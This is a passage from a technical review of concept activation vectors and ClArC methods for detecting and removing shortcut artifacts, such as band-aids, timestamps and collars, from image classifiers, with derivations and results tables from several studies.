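The birds also provided a test of sensitivity, since the networks had to use the defining parts and the TCAV score for each part should therefore be far from 0.5. For VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the signal-CAV gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the classifier CAVs understated the networks' reliance on the parts. For ResNet-18, all the CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible.

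These tests favour the signal-CAV partly by design. They insert an artifact into randomly chosen images of a class, so the average difference between the altered and unaltered images directly estimates the artifact's effect, and the signal-CAV computes that difference. Natural artifacts are not distributed at random, so the tests do not show that the signal-CAV is equally accurate for band-aids or shirt collars. They do show that classifier CAVs can be far off even under favourable conditions.

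### The effect on a correction

A better direction should lead to a better correction. Pahde and colleagues tested this with RR-ClArC, which fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the CAV. They chose the penalty's strength separately for each CAV. The table shows accuracy on biased and clean test sets. The artifact is brightness in Bone Age and a timestamp in ISIC 2019.

| Network and artifact | Biased, uncorrected | Biased, SVM CAV | Biased, signal-CAV | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, signal-CAV |
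|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

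The signal-CAV's advantage is clearest for the timestamp in VGG-16. It raised accuracy on biased images to 0.69, while no classifier CAV raised it above 0.37, and it lowered clean accuracy by only two points. Artifact relevance fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the signal-CAV and to 0.54 with the best classifier CAV. For brightness in VGG-16, the SVM's CAV did almost as well as the signal-CAV on biased images, but it lowered clean accuracy from 0.78 to 0.69, whereas the signal-CAV left it unchanged.

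Results for the other two networks were less clear. For brightness in ResNet-18, the SVM and logistic regression both beat the signal-CAV, possibly because other useful signals correlate with the artifact direction. For the timestamp in the same network, the signal-CAV nearly closed the gap between biased and clean accuracy, but partly by lowering clean accuracy by eight points. Artifact relevance also fell only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.28 in ResNet-18 and from 0.55 to 0.52 in EfficientNet-B0.

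The team also corrected the networks for the real band-aids in ISIC 2019. In VGG-16, the signal-CAV reduced artifact relevance from 0.51 to 0.31, and the classifier CAVs reduced it to between 0.43 and 0.50. In ResNet-18, the choice of CAV made no difference to accuracy on images with pasted band-aids. In EfficientNet-B0, the signal-CAV lowered that accuracy slightly, from 0.82 to 0.79. The accuracy results are a weak test because both networks relied little on the band-aids before correction, and the automatic cutting and pasting was prone to errors.

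Pahde and colleagues do not recommend the signal-CAV for every purpose. A classifier CAV may be better for deciding whether a sample contains the concept, as when searching a dataset for more images with a band-aid. It can therefore make sense to use a classifier CAV to complete the labels and a signal-CAV to correct the network.

### Choosing the layer

A CAV belongs to one layer, and the same artifact can be easy to represent in one layer and hard in another. Early layers respond to simple patterns, such as edges and colours at particular positions, while later layers respond to more abstract features, such as a band-aid, wherever they appear in the image. Many researchers simply use one of the last layers, as Dreyer and colleagues did when they chose the last convolutional layer for all their networks.

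Anders and colleagues compared the input (layer 0) with layers 4 and 10 of VGG-16. They fine-tuned the network with A-ClArC, using a CAV from each layer in turn, and then added the same CAV to the activations of all test images. The corrected network was most accurate with the CAV from the input when the artifact was a pattern of jigsaw pieces that always covers the same pixels, and with the CAV from layer 10 when it was the mannequin heads in "stole", which vary in position and pose. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the artifact added to the test images also differed between layers.

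They therefore also looked at heatmaps of the CAVs. For the laptop lid, the layer 4 CAV highlighted the whole outline, and the layer 10 CAV only its corners. For the mannequin heads, the layer 4 CAV responded to both the head and the stole, and the layer 10 CAV almost only to the head. In coloured MNIST, the CAV for a blue tint was more precise at the input than after the first convolutional layer. The input CAV concentrated on the red and green channels, which is correct because turning a white digit blue means lowering those two.

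The band-aids in ISIC 2019 are closer to the mannequin heads, since they vary in colour, shape and position. When the team added the band-aid CAV to the input, the average probability of "melanocytic nevus" fell from 0.51 to 0.00, although band-aids should make the network favour this class. Adding the CAVs at layers 4 and 10 raised it to 0.94, so both represent something that the network associates with moles. In the heatmaps, the layer 4 CAV also responded to the mole itself in some images, while the layer 10 CAV responded clearly to the band-aid.

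This pattern is plausible and fits the results from SpRAy, where simple artifacts also separated best at the input. But most of the evidence consists of a few examples and heatmaps, and Dreyer and colleagues later showed that a good heatmap proves little. The best depth also depends on the method. The images with the laptop lid formed the clearest cluster at the input, but suppressing the lid worked best at layer 4. An analyst can use the artifact's complexity to guess which layer to try first, but still has to compare several.

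### Artifacts that come with other features

Even in the right layer, a CAV can include more than the artifact. Anders and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to predict gender on Adience, a collection of face photographs, and the network used shirt collars as a sign that a face was male. To compute a CAV for collars, they used only images of men, with and without collars. This keeps general differences between men and women out of the CAV, but it does not remove features that go with collars among men.

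One such feature was uncovered ears. The heatmap of the CAV at layer 10 lay mostly on the collar, but the ears also received some relevance. The team had meant to remove only the collar, but projecting out the CAV also reduced the influence of the ears. Earlier work had found that networks use visible ears as a sign of a male face, so the ears may be an artifact too, and reducing their influence may have done little harm.

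The direction also transferred poorly to women. In photographs of women with collars, the CAV located the collar less precisely, and the projection did not reliably reduce the collar's relevance, which increased in one image. The team had hardly any examples of women with collars from which to compute the CAV, although these are the people the shortcut harms.

The rounded corners in "stole", which always appear with the same blue stole, are a more extreme case. At layer 4, the projection reduced the relevance of the corners. At layer 10, it mainly reduced the relevance of the blue stole, and the relevance of the corners increased. The CAV represented both features, and each layer responded more strongly to a different one.

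### Separating entangled directions

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) looked for a general remedy in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. They computed signal-CAVs for the 40 labelled attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", had similar CAVs, while those that rarely do, such as "mustache" and "makeup", had CAVs that pointed in opposite directions.

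Their method computes all the CAVs jointly and penalises any pair that is not at right angles. If the rows of a matrix $C$ are the CAVs, scaled to length 1, then $CC^\top$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}$ is the usual objective of the signal-CAV and the second term is zero when all the CAVs are at right angles. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two, and a further weight can make the penalty stricter for selected pairs.

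The CAVs became almost perfectly orthogonal within 300 rounds of training. To check that they still represented their concepts, Erogullari and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well each CAV separated images with and without its concept. The average AUC fell only slightly, rising for some concepts, such as "pale skin", and falling for others, such as "young". Values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 worked well in VGG-16. The AUC dropped sharply at much larger values because the penalty outweighed the concepts.

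The AUC is a doubtful check, however, because the classifier CAV in the two-neuron example separates the two groups perfectly and still points 45 degrees away from the true direction. Using the CAVs to change something is a more informative test. Erogullari and colleagues added the "necktie" CAV to the internal code of an image generator. The ordinary CAV gave people neckties but also moustaches and glasses, while the orthogonal one added mainly the necktie.

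They also tested the method on a shortcut by training a VGG-16 to recognise blond hair, with a timestamp on 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. A white box appeared in half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without, so the two artifacts were correlated. Projecting out the ordinary timestamp CAV with P-ClArC improved accuracy only slightly on images with timestamps and significantly reduced it on clean images. With the orthogonal CAV, the corrected network did well on both. The orthogonal CAV's heatmap highlighted only the timestamp, whereas the ordinary CAV's also highlighted the box.

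This is good evidence that the method can help, but it comes from one network and one pair of inserted artifacts. A basic objection to making the directions orthogonal is that the true directions may not be. In the two-neuron example, the artifact moves the activations along $(1, 0)$ and the distractor moves them along $(1, 1)$, so any method that makes the two directions orthogonal must get at least one of them wrong. Erogullari and colleagues point out that a layer usually has far more neurons than there are concepts, so the directions can all be orthogonal. But they need not be, especially for features that look alike, such as a beard and a moustache.

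The method also needs labels for the other feature, and images in which the two features occur separately. In the timestamp experiment, half of the timestamps had no box. There are no such images for the rounded corners and the blue stole, so the penalty could not determine which direction belongs to which feature. The analyst would have to create the missing images, for example by rounding the corners of other photographs. The average change in activations would then give the direction without a CAV. A good CAV estimate therefore matters most for features that are hard to edit, such as collars and mannequin heads.

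## Projecting the direction out without retraining

P-ClArC is the simplest way to use an artifact direction. The analyst chooses a layer and inserts one fixed calculation after it, and the trained weights stay as they are. The calculation replaces each sample's activation along the artifact direction with the average activation of clean samples along that direction. Anders and colleagues define it as

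$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)\,x + vv^\top z,$$

where $x$ is the vector of activations at the chosen layer, $v$ is the CAV scaled to length 1, $z$ is the mean activation vector of the clean samples and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $v^\top x$ is a single number, the sample's position along $v$. Multiplying it by $v$ again gives the part of $x$ that lies along the artifact direction. The first term subtracts this part, and the second puts the clean average's part in its place. Everything at right angles to $v$ stays the same. The calculation also works on pixels, in which case it comes before the first layer.

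Dreyer and colleagues write the same step as adding a multiple of the CAV, with an amount that depends on the sample. For a CAV of length 1, this gives

$$h(x) = x + \gamma(x)\,v, \qquad \gamma(x) = v^\top(z - x).$$

The projection moves each sample along $v$ until its position along $v$ matches the clean average, so the later layers cannot get any information from that position. Therefore $h(x + cv) = h(x)$ for any number $c$, and the projection cancels any artifact that shifts the activations exactly along $v$, however strong it is.

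With $z$ as the target, the average of the clean samples stays the same, and each clean sample moves only by its own deviation from that average. Delzer and Bender explain the choice by saying that clean samples should ideally remain almost unchanged. Setting the position along $v$ to zero would also make it uninformative, but clean samples rarely average zero there, because activations in many layers cannot be negative. The later layers might then receive combinations of activations that never occurred in training.

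One equation in the original paper gives the label 1 to clean samples, while later parts of the paper use 1 for samples with the artifact, as here. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of $v$, which makes no difference because $v$ occurs twice in $vv^\top$. But using the wrong group for $z$ would give every sample the average activation of the samples *with* the artifact. A-ClArC uses this version of the formula, but then fine-tunes the network. Without fine-tuning, the network would tend to assign every sample to the artifact's class.

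### Folding the projection into the weights

Anders and colleagues illustrate the method with logistic regression, where a sample belongs to the positive class if the score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ is above zero. Putting $h(x)$ in place of $x$ gives another logistic regression with different weights and a different bias:

$$w' = w - (v^\top w)\,v, \qquad b' = b + (v^\top w)(v^\top z).$$

The new weights are orthogonal to $v$, so movement along $v$ no longer affects the score. The new bias includes the average contribution of clean samples along $v$, which keeps their average score the same. The model therefore needs only one correction, with no extra calculation for each sample. The same works in a neural network if a fully connected layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ follows the projection. That layer's new weights are $W(I - vv^\top)$ and its new bias is $b + Wvv^\top z$.

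For example, suppose the first of two activations measures a useful feature and the second measures the artifact. The weights are $(1, 2)$, the bias is 0 and the clean average is $z = (0, 0)$. A sample from the negative class has the activations $(-1, 0)$ and a score of $-1$, so the model classifies it correctly. The artifact changes the activations to $(-1, 3)$ and raises the score to 5, so the model assigns the sample to the positive class.

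The artifact moves the activations along $(0, 1)$. With $v = (0, 1)$, the new weights are $(1, 0)$, the bias remains 0, and both versions of the sample score $-1$. If the clean average had been $(0, 1)$, the weights would be the same but the bias would be 2.

Now suppose that the analyst has estimated the direction as $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which is 37 degrees away from the true one. Then $v^\top w = 2.2$, and the new weights are

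$$w' = (1, 2) - 2.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.32,\ 0.24).$$

| Sample | No correction | $v = (0, 1)$ | $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without the artifact, $(-1, 0)$ | −1 | −1 | 0.32 |
| With the artifact, $(-1, 3)$ | 5 | −1 | 1.04 |

The artifact used to raise the score by 6 and now raises it by only 0.72, a reduction of 88%. But the model still misclassifies the sample with the artifact, and it now misclassifies the clean sample too. The weight of the useful feature has changed from 1 to $-0.32$, so evidence for the positive class now counts against it. Measuring only the model's sensitivity to the artifact would show a large improvement despite these errors.

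The angle also determines how much of the artifact remains in the activations. If the artifact moves them at an angle $\theta$ to $v$, the projection leaves a fraction $\sin\theta$ of the movement's length. In the example, the cosine is 0.8, so 60% of the movement remains. For the CAVs that Dreyer and colleagues tested in VGG-16, projecting out a signal-CAV (cosine above 0.9) would leave less than 44% of the average movement caused by the artifact, and projecting out a classifier CAV (cosine below 0.6) would leave more than 80%.

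These percentages describe the activations, and the effect on the output can differ. In the example, 60% of the movement remains, but only 12% of its effect on the score does, because the new weights respond weakly to the remainder. With other weights, the effect could be larger. A direction that looks well aligned can still leave a substantial part of the artifact for later layers to use.

### The assumption about other concepts

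Anders and colleagues assume that every other concept lies at right angles to $v$, in which case the projection removes the artifact and nothing else. For logistic regression, one can calculate what happens when the assumption fails. Let $u$ be the direction of a useful concept. Before the correction, moving one unit along $u$ changes the score by $w^\top u$. Afterwards, the change is

$$w^\top u - (v^\top w)(v^\top u).$$

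The last product is the damage. It is zero if $u$ and $v$ are at right angles or if the model does not respond to $v$. Otherwise it grows with the overlap between the concepts and the model's reliance on $v$, so the same overlap does more harm in a model with a strong shortcut, which is also the model that most needs correcting.

One argument for the assumption is that activation spaces have many dimensions. Two random directions in a space with 512 dimensions, the number of channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The directions of unrelated concepts could therefore be nearly orthogonal by chance.

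Concepts that occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie" in CelebA, are harder to remove separately because their CAVs are similar. Erogullari and colleagues warn that removing one may change the other. The network may represent the concepts along overlapping directions, or the directions may be distinct and the CAVs may mix them because the labels are correlated. The cosine between the two CAVs cannot distinguish these cases. In either case, projecting out the necktie CAV with P-ClArC would also remove part of the network's evidence about beards.

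Delzer and Bender expect the assumption to fail most often when the dataset is small or the network's representations are highly entangled. A suitable layer can reduce the problem, but finding one may take an extensive search. P-ClArC also applies the projection to all samples, including those without the artifact. *Reactive ClArC*, described in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), makes the projection conditional, mainly to limit the harm this causes.

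P-ClArC also applies the same projection to every class. A mannequin's head is irrelevant to the ImageNet class "stole", but it may help a network recognise "wig", another ImageNet class. If an analyst projects out the head to correct "stole", the network also loses this information for "wig".

Some shortcuts have no obvious clean value. For a watermark, clean means absent, but Delzer and Bender also studied shortcuts based on gender and colour casts, where they had to decide arbitrarily which gender or colour counted as clean. If they chose "male", P-ClArC would set the activation along the gender direction to the average for men in every photograph, including those of women. That direction would no longer carry information about gender, but the result would depend on their choice of $z$.

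A network may also have several shortcuts. *Reactive Model Correction* takes one CAV for each artifact and computes the clean average from samples free of all of them. The directions have to be removed together, because removing them one after another can bring the first one back. Take $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $z = (0, 0)$. The activations $(0, 1)$ have no component along $v_1$, but projecting out $v_2$ turns them into $(-0.48, 0.36)$, which have a component of $-0.48$ along $v_1$. Removing both directions jointly solves this, although here it leaves nothing, because the two directions span the whole two-dimensional space. Losing a few dimensions matters less in a large layer, but each additional direction may remove something useful.

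### Suppressing a feature and unlearning it

Anders and colleagues distinguish between suppressing a feature and unlearning it. P-ClArC suppresses the artifact. The later layers would still respond to it, but the projection keeps it from reaching them, and removing the projection restores the shortcut in full. In A-ClArC, fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so the network unlearns the artifact and can learn to rely more on other features.

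Anders and colleagues did not expect P-ClArC to improve generalisation, because without retraining the network cannot learn new features or learn to use the remaining ones better. It may still correctly classify more of the images that the artifact would have caused it to get wrong, such as a melanoma beside a band-aid. But there is no reason to expect it to become better at recognising melanomas without band-aids.

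Delzer and Bender consider the original setting, where the artifact occurs in only one class, and describe a case in which suppression is enough. In this case, the model's decision boundary and the ideal boundary give the same answers for all clean samples and differ only for samples with the artifact. The projection moves every sample to a region where the two boundaries agree, so the old classifier gives the right answer without fine-tuning. In the logistic regression above, for example, clean samples have a second activation of 0, so the rule $x_1 + 2x_2 > 0$ reduces to the ideal rule $x_1 > 0$.

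But a model may also learn to treat the *absence* of the artifact as evidence against the positive class. Suppose the bias in the example is $-3$ instead of 0. A clean positive sample with activations $(2, 0)$ then scores $-1$ and is misclassified. Adding the artifact changes its activations to $(2, 3)$ and raises its score to 5, so the model classifies it correctly. After a perfect projection with $v = (0, 1)$, both versions score $-1$. The model no longer uses the artifact, but it now gets both versions wrong because its threshold is still set for positive samples that usually have the artifact.

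The skin-lesion classifier that Nauta and colleagues tested seems to have had this problem, because it recognised far fewer benign lesions without a coloured patch than with one. Its specificity fell when they painted skin over the patches. A perfect projection would lower specificity on those images by roughly the same amount, since it would also hide the patch without teaching the network anything more about lesions. Accuracy on the ordinary test set would fall, but the classifier would no longer mistake malignant lesions for benign ones merely because they were beside a patch.

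If suppression isn't enough, one can fine-tune the layers after the projection, as Delzer and Bender suggest. The earlier layers must stay frozen, because otherwise they might learn to represent the artifact along a different direction, and the old projection would no longer remove it. However, fine-tuning gives up much of P-ClArC's practical advantage, because it requires training data and can change the rest of the model.

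### The original experiments

Anders and colleagues did not expect P-ClArC to improve accuracy in general, so they mainly tested whether it could cancel an artifact's influence on the output and on the relevance maps. They used coloured MNIST, ImageNet, ISIC 2019 and Adience. The artifacts in these datasets range from one they had created to one that was part of the photographs and hard to separate from other features.

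As a control, the coloured MNIST experiment compared projecting out the CAV for the colour with projecting out a random vector. Any projection alters the activations, so without this comparison one couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from removing the colour or simply from disturbing the network. The networks for the digits 2 and 4 are less informative because they had hardly learned the shortcut.

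Projecting out a random vector is a good control for whether the direction matters, but a very weak one for whether the projection harms the network. In a space with $m$ dimensions, it removes on average only $1/m$ of a vector's squared length. An MNIST image in colour has $28 \times 28 \times 3 = 2{,}352$ values, so a random projection of the pixels would remove about 0.04%. A CAV comes from real differences between images, so it is much more likely to overlap with features that the network uses. Projecting out the CAV of an unrelated concept, such as the slant of the digits, would be a stricter comparison.

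For ImageNet, the team took an artifact from the class "stole" and added its CAV to the activations of test images at layer 4 of VGG-16. The average score for the true class fell from 0.91 to 0.48. Applying P-ClArC at the same layer raised it to 0.87, recovering about nine tenths of the drop. These scores are normalised averages of the network's outputs, not probabilities or accuracies, so they don't show how many images changed class.

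The test is more informative about side effects than about the artifact, because P-ClArC always removes whatever a tester adds along the same CAV. The remaining gap of 0.04 must therefore come from replacing the original images' own activations along $v$ with the clean average, not from the added artifact. The gap is small, which suggests that the projection did little harm on average at this layer, though individual images or classes may have changed more.

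For the band-aids in ISIC 2019, the effect of the projection depends on the layer. At the input, adding the band-aid CAV made the network less likely to predict a mole, so projecting out this direction would be unlikely to remove the shortcut. At layers 4 and 10, adding the CAV had the expected effect, so a projection there removes something the network uses to predict a mole. Layer 10 is the safer choice, because the layer 4 CAV sometimes responded to the mole itself.

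P-ClArC was least successful on Adience. The network had learned to treat shirt collars as a sign that a face was male, so adding a collar should lower the probability of "female", and a successful correction should restore it to its original level. Before the collar was added, the probability averaged 0.49, but P-ClArC overshot this and raised it to 0.60.

As with "stole", a remaining effect of the added collar cannot explain the difference. One likely cause is that the CAV also represented uncovered ears, so projecting it out removed more evidence for "male" than removing the collar alone would have. Real collars in the test photographs could also contribute, since they would already have influenced the original average of 0.49. In that case, part of the increase would be a proper correction.

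Anders and colleagues also measured how often the projection flipped the predicted gender at different layers. Flips show that the projection changed decisions and not only scores, but counting them doesn't show whether the predictions improved. A change from "male" to "female" corrects the prediction for a woman in a collar but makes it wrong for a man. The average probability has a similar weakness, because many confident predictions in both directions can average to about 0.5.

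The correction often failed on photographs of women with collars. The direction $v$ was computed from photographs of men, and a collar may move the activations differently when the face is a woman's. The projection removes only the part of this movement that lies along $v$. The clean average could cause a further error if it came from men without collars. If $v$ overlaps with other differences between men and women, the projection would then move a woman's activations towards those of an average man, even if she wore no collar.

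## Applying the projection only when the artifact is present

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva and colleagues object that P-ClArC can suppress features the network needs, because it changes every input. For example, a network may treat hurdles as a sign of a horse. If the direction for hurdles overlaps with the one for stripes, projecting out the hurdle direction makes zebras harder to tell from horses, even in photographs without a hurdle.

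*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports the same kind of damage. In its experiments with irrelevant patterns attached to images of one class, P-ClArC narrowed the gap between images with and without the pattern but lowered clean and overall accuracy to "unacceptable levels".

### Clean images along the artifact direction

P-ClArC would leave clean images unchanged if they all had the same value along the artifact direction. Bareeva and colleagues tested this in two ResNet-18 networks by comparing 500 random clean images with images containing an artifact. One artifact was the "reflection" in ISIC 2019, bright spots that look like a lamp reflected on the skin. The clean images varied considerably along its direction, and those with pale skin or white patches had especially high values. The projection would suppress these features, which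 may matter for the diagnosis.

The other artifact was a green box next to a computer-generated bird. The network had learned to use the box to predict class 1. Clean birds of class 1 also had high values along the box direction, so the projection moved them towards class 0.

The overlaps were even stronger in an EfficientNet-B0 with ten artifacts. Eight of the ten artifact directions had an absolute cosine above 0.7 with the average direction of at least one class. The layer's many dimensions therefore did not keep the concepts separate in this network.

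### Choosing which artifacts to remove

To make the projection conditional, R-ClArC adds a *condition-generating function* $r$, which takes an input $x$ and returns the set of known artifacts to suppress. If the set is empty, the activations stay as they are. Otherwise, R-ClArC projects out the directions of the selected artifacts jointly, using the same formula as P-ClArC:

$$h_r(a(x)) = \begin{cases} \tilde h\big(a(x),\, r(x)\big) & \text{if } r(x) \neq \varnothing,\\ a(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

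Here $\tilde h$ is the joint projection. The team tested three conditions.

| Condition | R-ClArC removes an artifact when | Needed at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | the network predicts a class associated with it | The uncorrected prediction and a list of classes for each artifact |
| Detected artifact | a detector finds it in the input | A trained detector for each artifact |
| Both | both of these are true | The prediction, the list and the detectors |

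The class condition is the easiest to set up. Band-aids are associated with moles, so R-ClArC projects out the band-aid direction only if the network first predicts "mole". It leaves images classified as melanoma unchanged, because the band-aid has not caused a wrong prediction for them. But it also alters every clean image that the network classifies as a mole.

Applying the projection only when a detector finds the artifact leaves images without the artifact unchanged, as long as the detector works. The detectors were linear SVMs that used the activations of the last convolutional layer, the same layer that the projection modified. Each detector's training set contained all available images with the artifact and up to five times as many without it.

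R-ClArC is more complex than P-ClArC. The projection can no longer be a permanent part of the weights, because some inputs must pass through unchanged. With the class condition, the network must also finish its first prediction before the later layers can run again on the corrected activations. *Reactive Model Correction* lists but does not test more selective conditions, such as whether the artifact was relevant to the prediction or whether an expert asks for a correction.

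### Why removing two artifacts can do more harm

Bareeva and colleagues illustrate the problem with points in three dimensions. Class 1 has 500 clean points around $(0, 8, 0)$, 500 points with artifact 1 around $(1, 8, 8)$, and 500 with artifact 2 around $(1, 1, 8)$. Class 2 has 500 clean points around $(6, 1, 1)$. They train a small network to separate the classes and apply the projections directly to the points.

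Measured between group centres, artifact 1 lies in the direction $(1, 0, 8)$ from the clean points of class 1, and artifact 2 lies in the direction $(1, -7, 8)$. These directions differ by $(0, 7, 0)$, which lies entirely along the second coordinate. Removing both artifacts therefore removes the second coordinate too, although it is one of the main differences between the clean classes.

With the clean points of class 1 as the reference, the centre of class 2 moves as follows.

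| Artifacts removed | New centre of class 2 |
|---|---|
| None | (6, 1, 1) |
| Artifact 1 | (5.8, 1, −0.7) |
| Artifact 2 | (5.4, 4.9, −3.4) |
| Both | (5.8, 8, −0.7) |

Removing artifact 1 hardly affects class 2, but removing both artifacts gives the points of class 2 the second coordinate of class 1. Their new centre is closer to the clean points of class 1 than to their old centre. In the team's experiment, P-ClArC pushed many points of class 2 across the decision boundary. R-ClArC avoided this with either condition, because the network classified these points as class 2 and the detectors found no artifact in them.

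### Tests on synthetic birds

The team then tested VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 on two versions of FunnyBirds. To create a backdoor in the first, they added a green box to a third of the class 0 training images and relabelled these as class 1. The second has ten classes and ten background objects that serve as artifacts. Half of the class 0 training images contain between one and ten of these objects, and no other class contains any. Classes 0 to 3 differ only in their beaks, so the objects are an easy shortcut for identifying class 0.

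The signal-CAVs were computed from generated images with and without each artifact. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on clean test images and then on test images with an artifact.

| Network and version | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class | R-ClArC, artifact | R-ClArC, both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18, backdoor | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
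| VGG-16, backdoor | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, backdoor | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 99.4 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
| ResNet-18, ten objects | 93.3 / 100.0 | 3.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 | 92.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 |
| VGG-16, ten objects | 91.8 / 97.0 | 4.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 87.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ten objects | 86.6 / 97.0 | 10.7 / 0.0 | 83.4 / 0.0 | 82.9 / 1.5 | 83.4 / 1.5 |

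P-ClArC did severe damage when it suppressed all ten objects. In VGG-16, clean accuracy fell as P-ClArC suppressed more objects, while R-ClArC preserved it much better.

Some of P-ClArC's perfect scores are misleading. In the backdoor version, all the birds with a box belong to class 0, so a network that always predicts class 0 would classify them all correctly. ResNet-18's scores of 40.1% and 100% fit this behaviour exactly, and VGG-16's scores fit a network that always predicts class 1.

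The choice of clean average may have contributed to ResNet-18's failure. The team generated the clean comparison images from class 0 only. If the clean average came from these images, as their definition implies, then P-ClArC moved every class 1 bird to the average class 0 position along the box direction.

R-ClArC clearly repaired only one of the six networks. In the backdoored ResNet-18, the artifact condition raised accuracy on birds with a box from 12.1% to 97.0% with little loss of clean accuracy. In the other two backdoored networks, R-ClArC mostly preserved clean accuracy but didn't remove the backdoor.

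The version with ten objects is good for testing whether a method harms the model, but poor for testing whether it corrects the shortcut, because the test images have the objects only in class 0, where the shortcut gives the right answer. R-ClArC left EfficientNet-B0 unable to recognise class 0 birds with these objects.

Artifact relevance fell in all six networks, but their decisions did not always improve. In the backdoored VGG-16, the combined condition reduced artifact relevance from 22.7% to 11.3%, while accuracy on birds with a box remained at 27.3%.

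### Tests on skin lesions

On ISIC 2019, the team corrected for band-aids, skin markings and reflections together. The class condition linked band-aids to moles, reflections to benign keratosis, and skin markings to both. They evaluated the networks on ordinary test images with and without these artifacts, and on a poisoned set with a reflection pasted into every image.

| Network and test images | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class | R-ClArC, artifact | R-ClArC, both |
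|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ResNet-18, natural artifacts | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| ResNet-18, poisoned | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16, clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG-16, natural artifacts | 78.6 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| VGG-16, poisoned | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
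| EfficientNet-B0, natural artifacts | 83.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0, poisoned | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

The results on clean data support the objection to P-ClArC, which lowered the three networks' scores by 16 to 34 percentage points. R-ClArC with the combined condition lowered each network's score by less than one point.

The accuracy figures understate the damage to EfficientNet-B0. Its 51.5% accuracy is about the share of moles in the dataset. Its F1 score, averaged over the eight classes, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. This score combines the share of a class's cases that the network finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. A network that labels every image a mole would also score 8.5%, and it would miss every melanoma. The combined condition kept the F1 score at 81.2%.

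The results on poisoned images are more mixed. The class condition improved all three networks, but the artifact condition made ResNet-18 slightly worse. P-ClArC gave VGG-16 its highest accuracy, as one might expect when every image contains the artifact, but the class condition gave it a higher F1 score, 32.1% against 24.3%.

Artifact relevance on these images followed a similar pattern. In VGG-16, it fell from 46.3% to 21.1% with P-ClArC, 27.2% with the class condition and 38.6% with the artifact condition. In the other two networks, it fell from 22–24% to 18–22%, depending on the correction.

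### When the condition is wrong

Bareeva and colleagues attribute R-ClArC's weaker results in VGG-16 to conditions that did not trigger the correction when it was needed. The VGG-16 detector for reflections was 93.4% accurate on held-out images, but most of the shortcut's effect remained on the poisoned set, possibly because the team trained the detector on natural reflections and the network may represent pasted ones differently. The same could happen in a hospital if its band-aids differ from those in the training data.

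False alarms become more likely as the number of artifacts grows. In VGG-16, the detectors for the ten background objects were between 88.6% and 95.7% accurate. If their errors were independent and equally common in clean images, about half of the clean bird images would trigger at least one detector. Clean accuracy fell by only four points, so most false alarms probably did not change the model's prediction.

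A similar problem arises with *activation steering*, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) criticises methods that steer every input in the same way, since some inputs need no change. Conditional activation steering (CAST), by Lee and colleagues, is close to R-ClArC's artifact condition. According to *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), CAST steers with a "behaviour vector" only if the cosine similarity between the current activations and a separate "condition vector" exceeds a threshold. R-ClArC also separates detection from removal, using an SVM to detect the artifact and the signal-CAV to remove it.

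*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses conditional steering to reduce the effect of an argument's content on a model's judgement of its logic. The direction of steering depends on whether the activations indicate a valid or an invalid argument. In a small Llama model, a variant of CAST raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. This is evidence that adding a condition to steering can help reduce an unwanted influence on a model's answers, though the task is very different from removing the influence of a band-aid.

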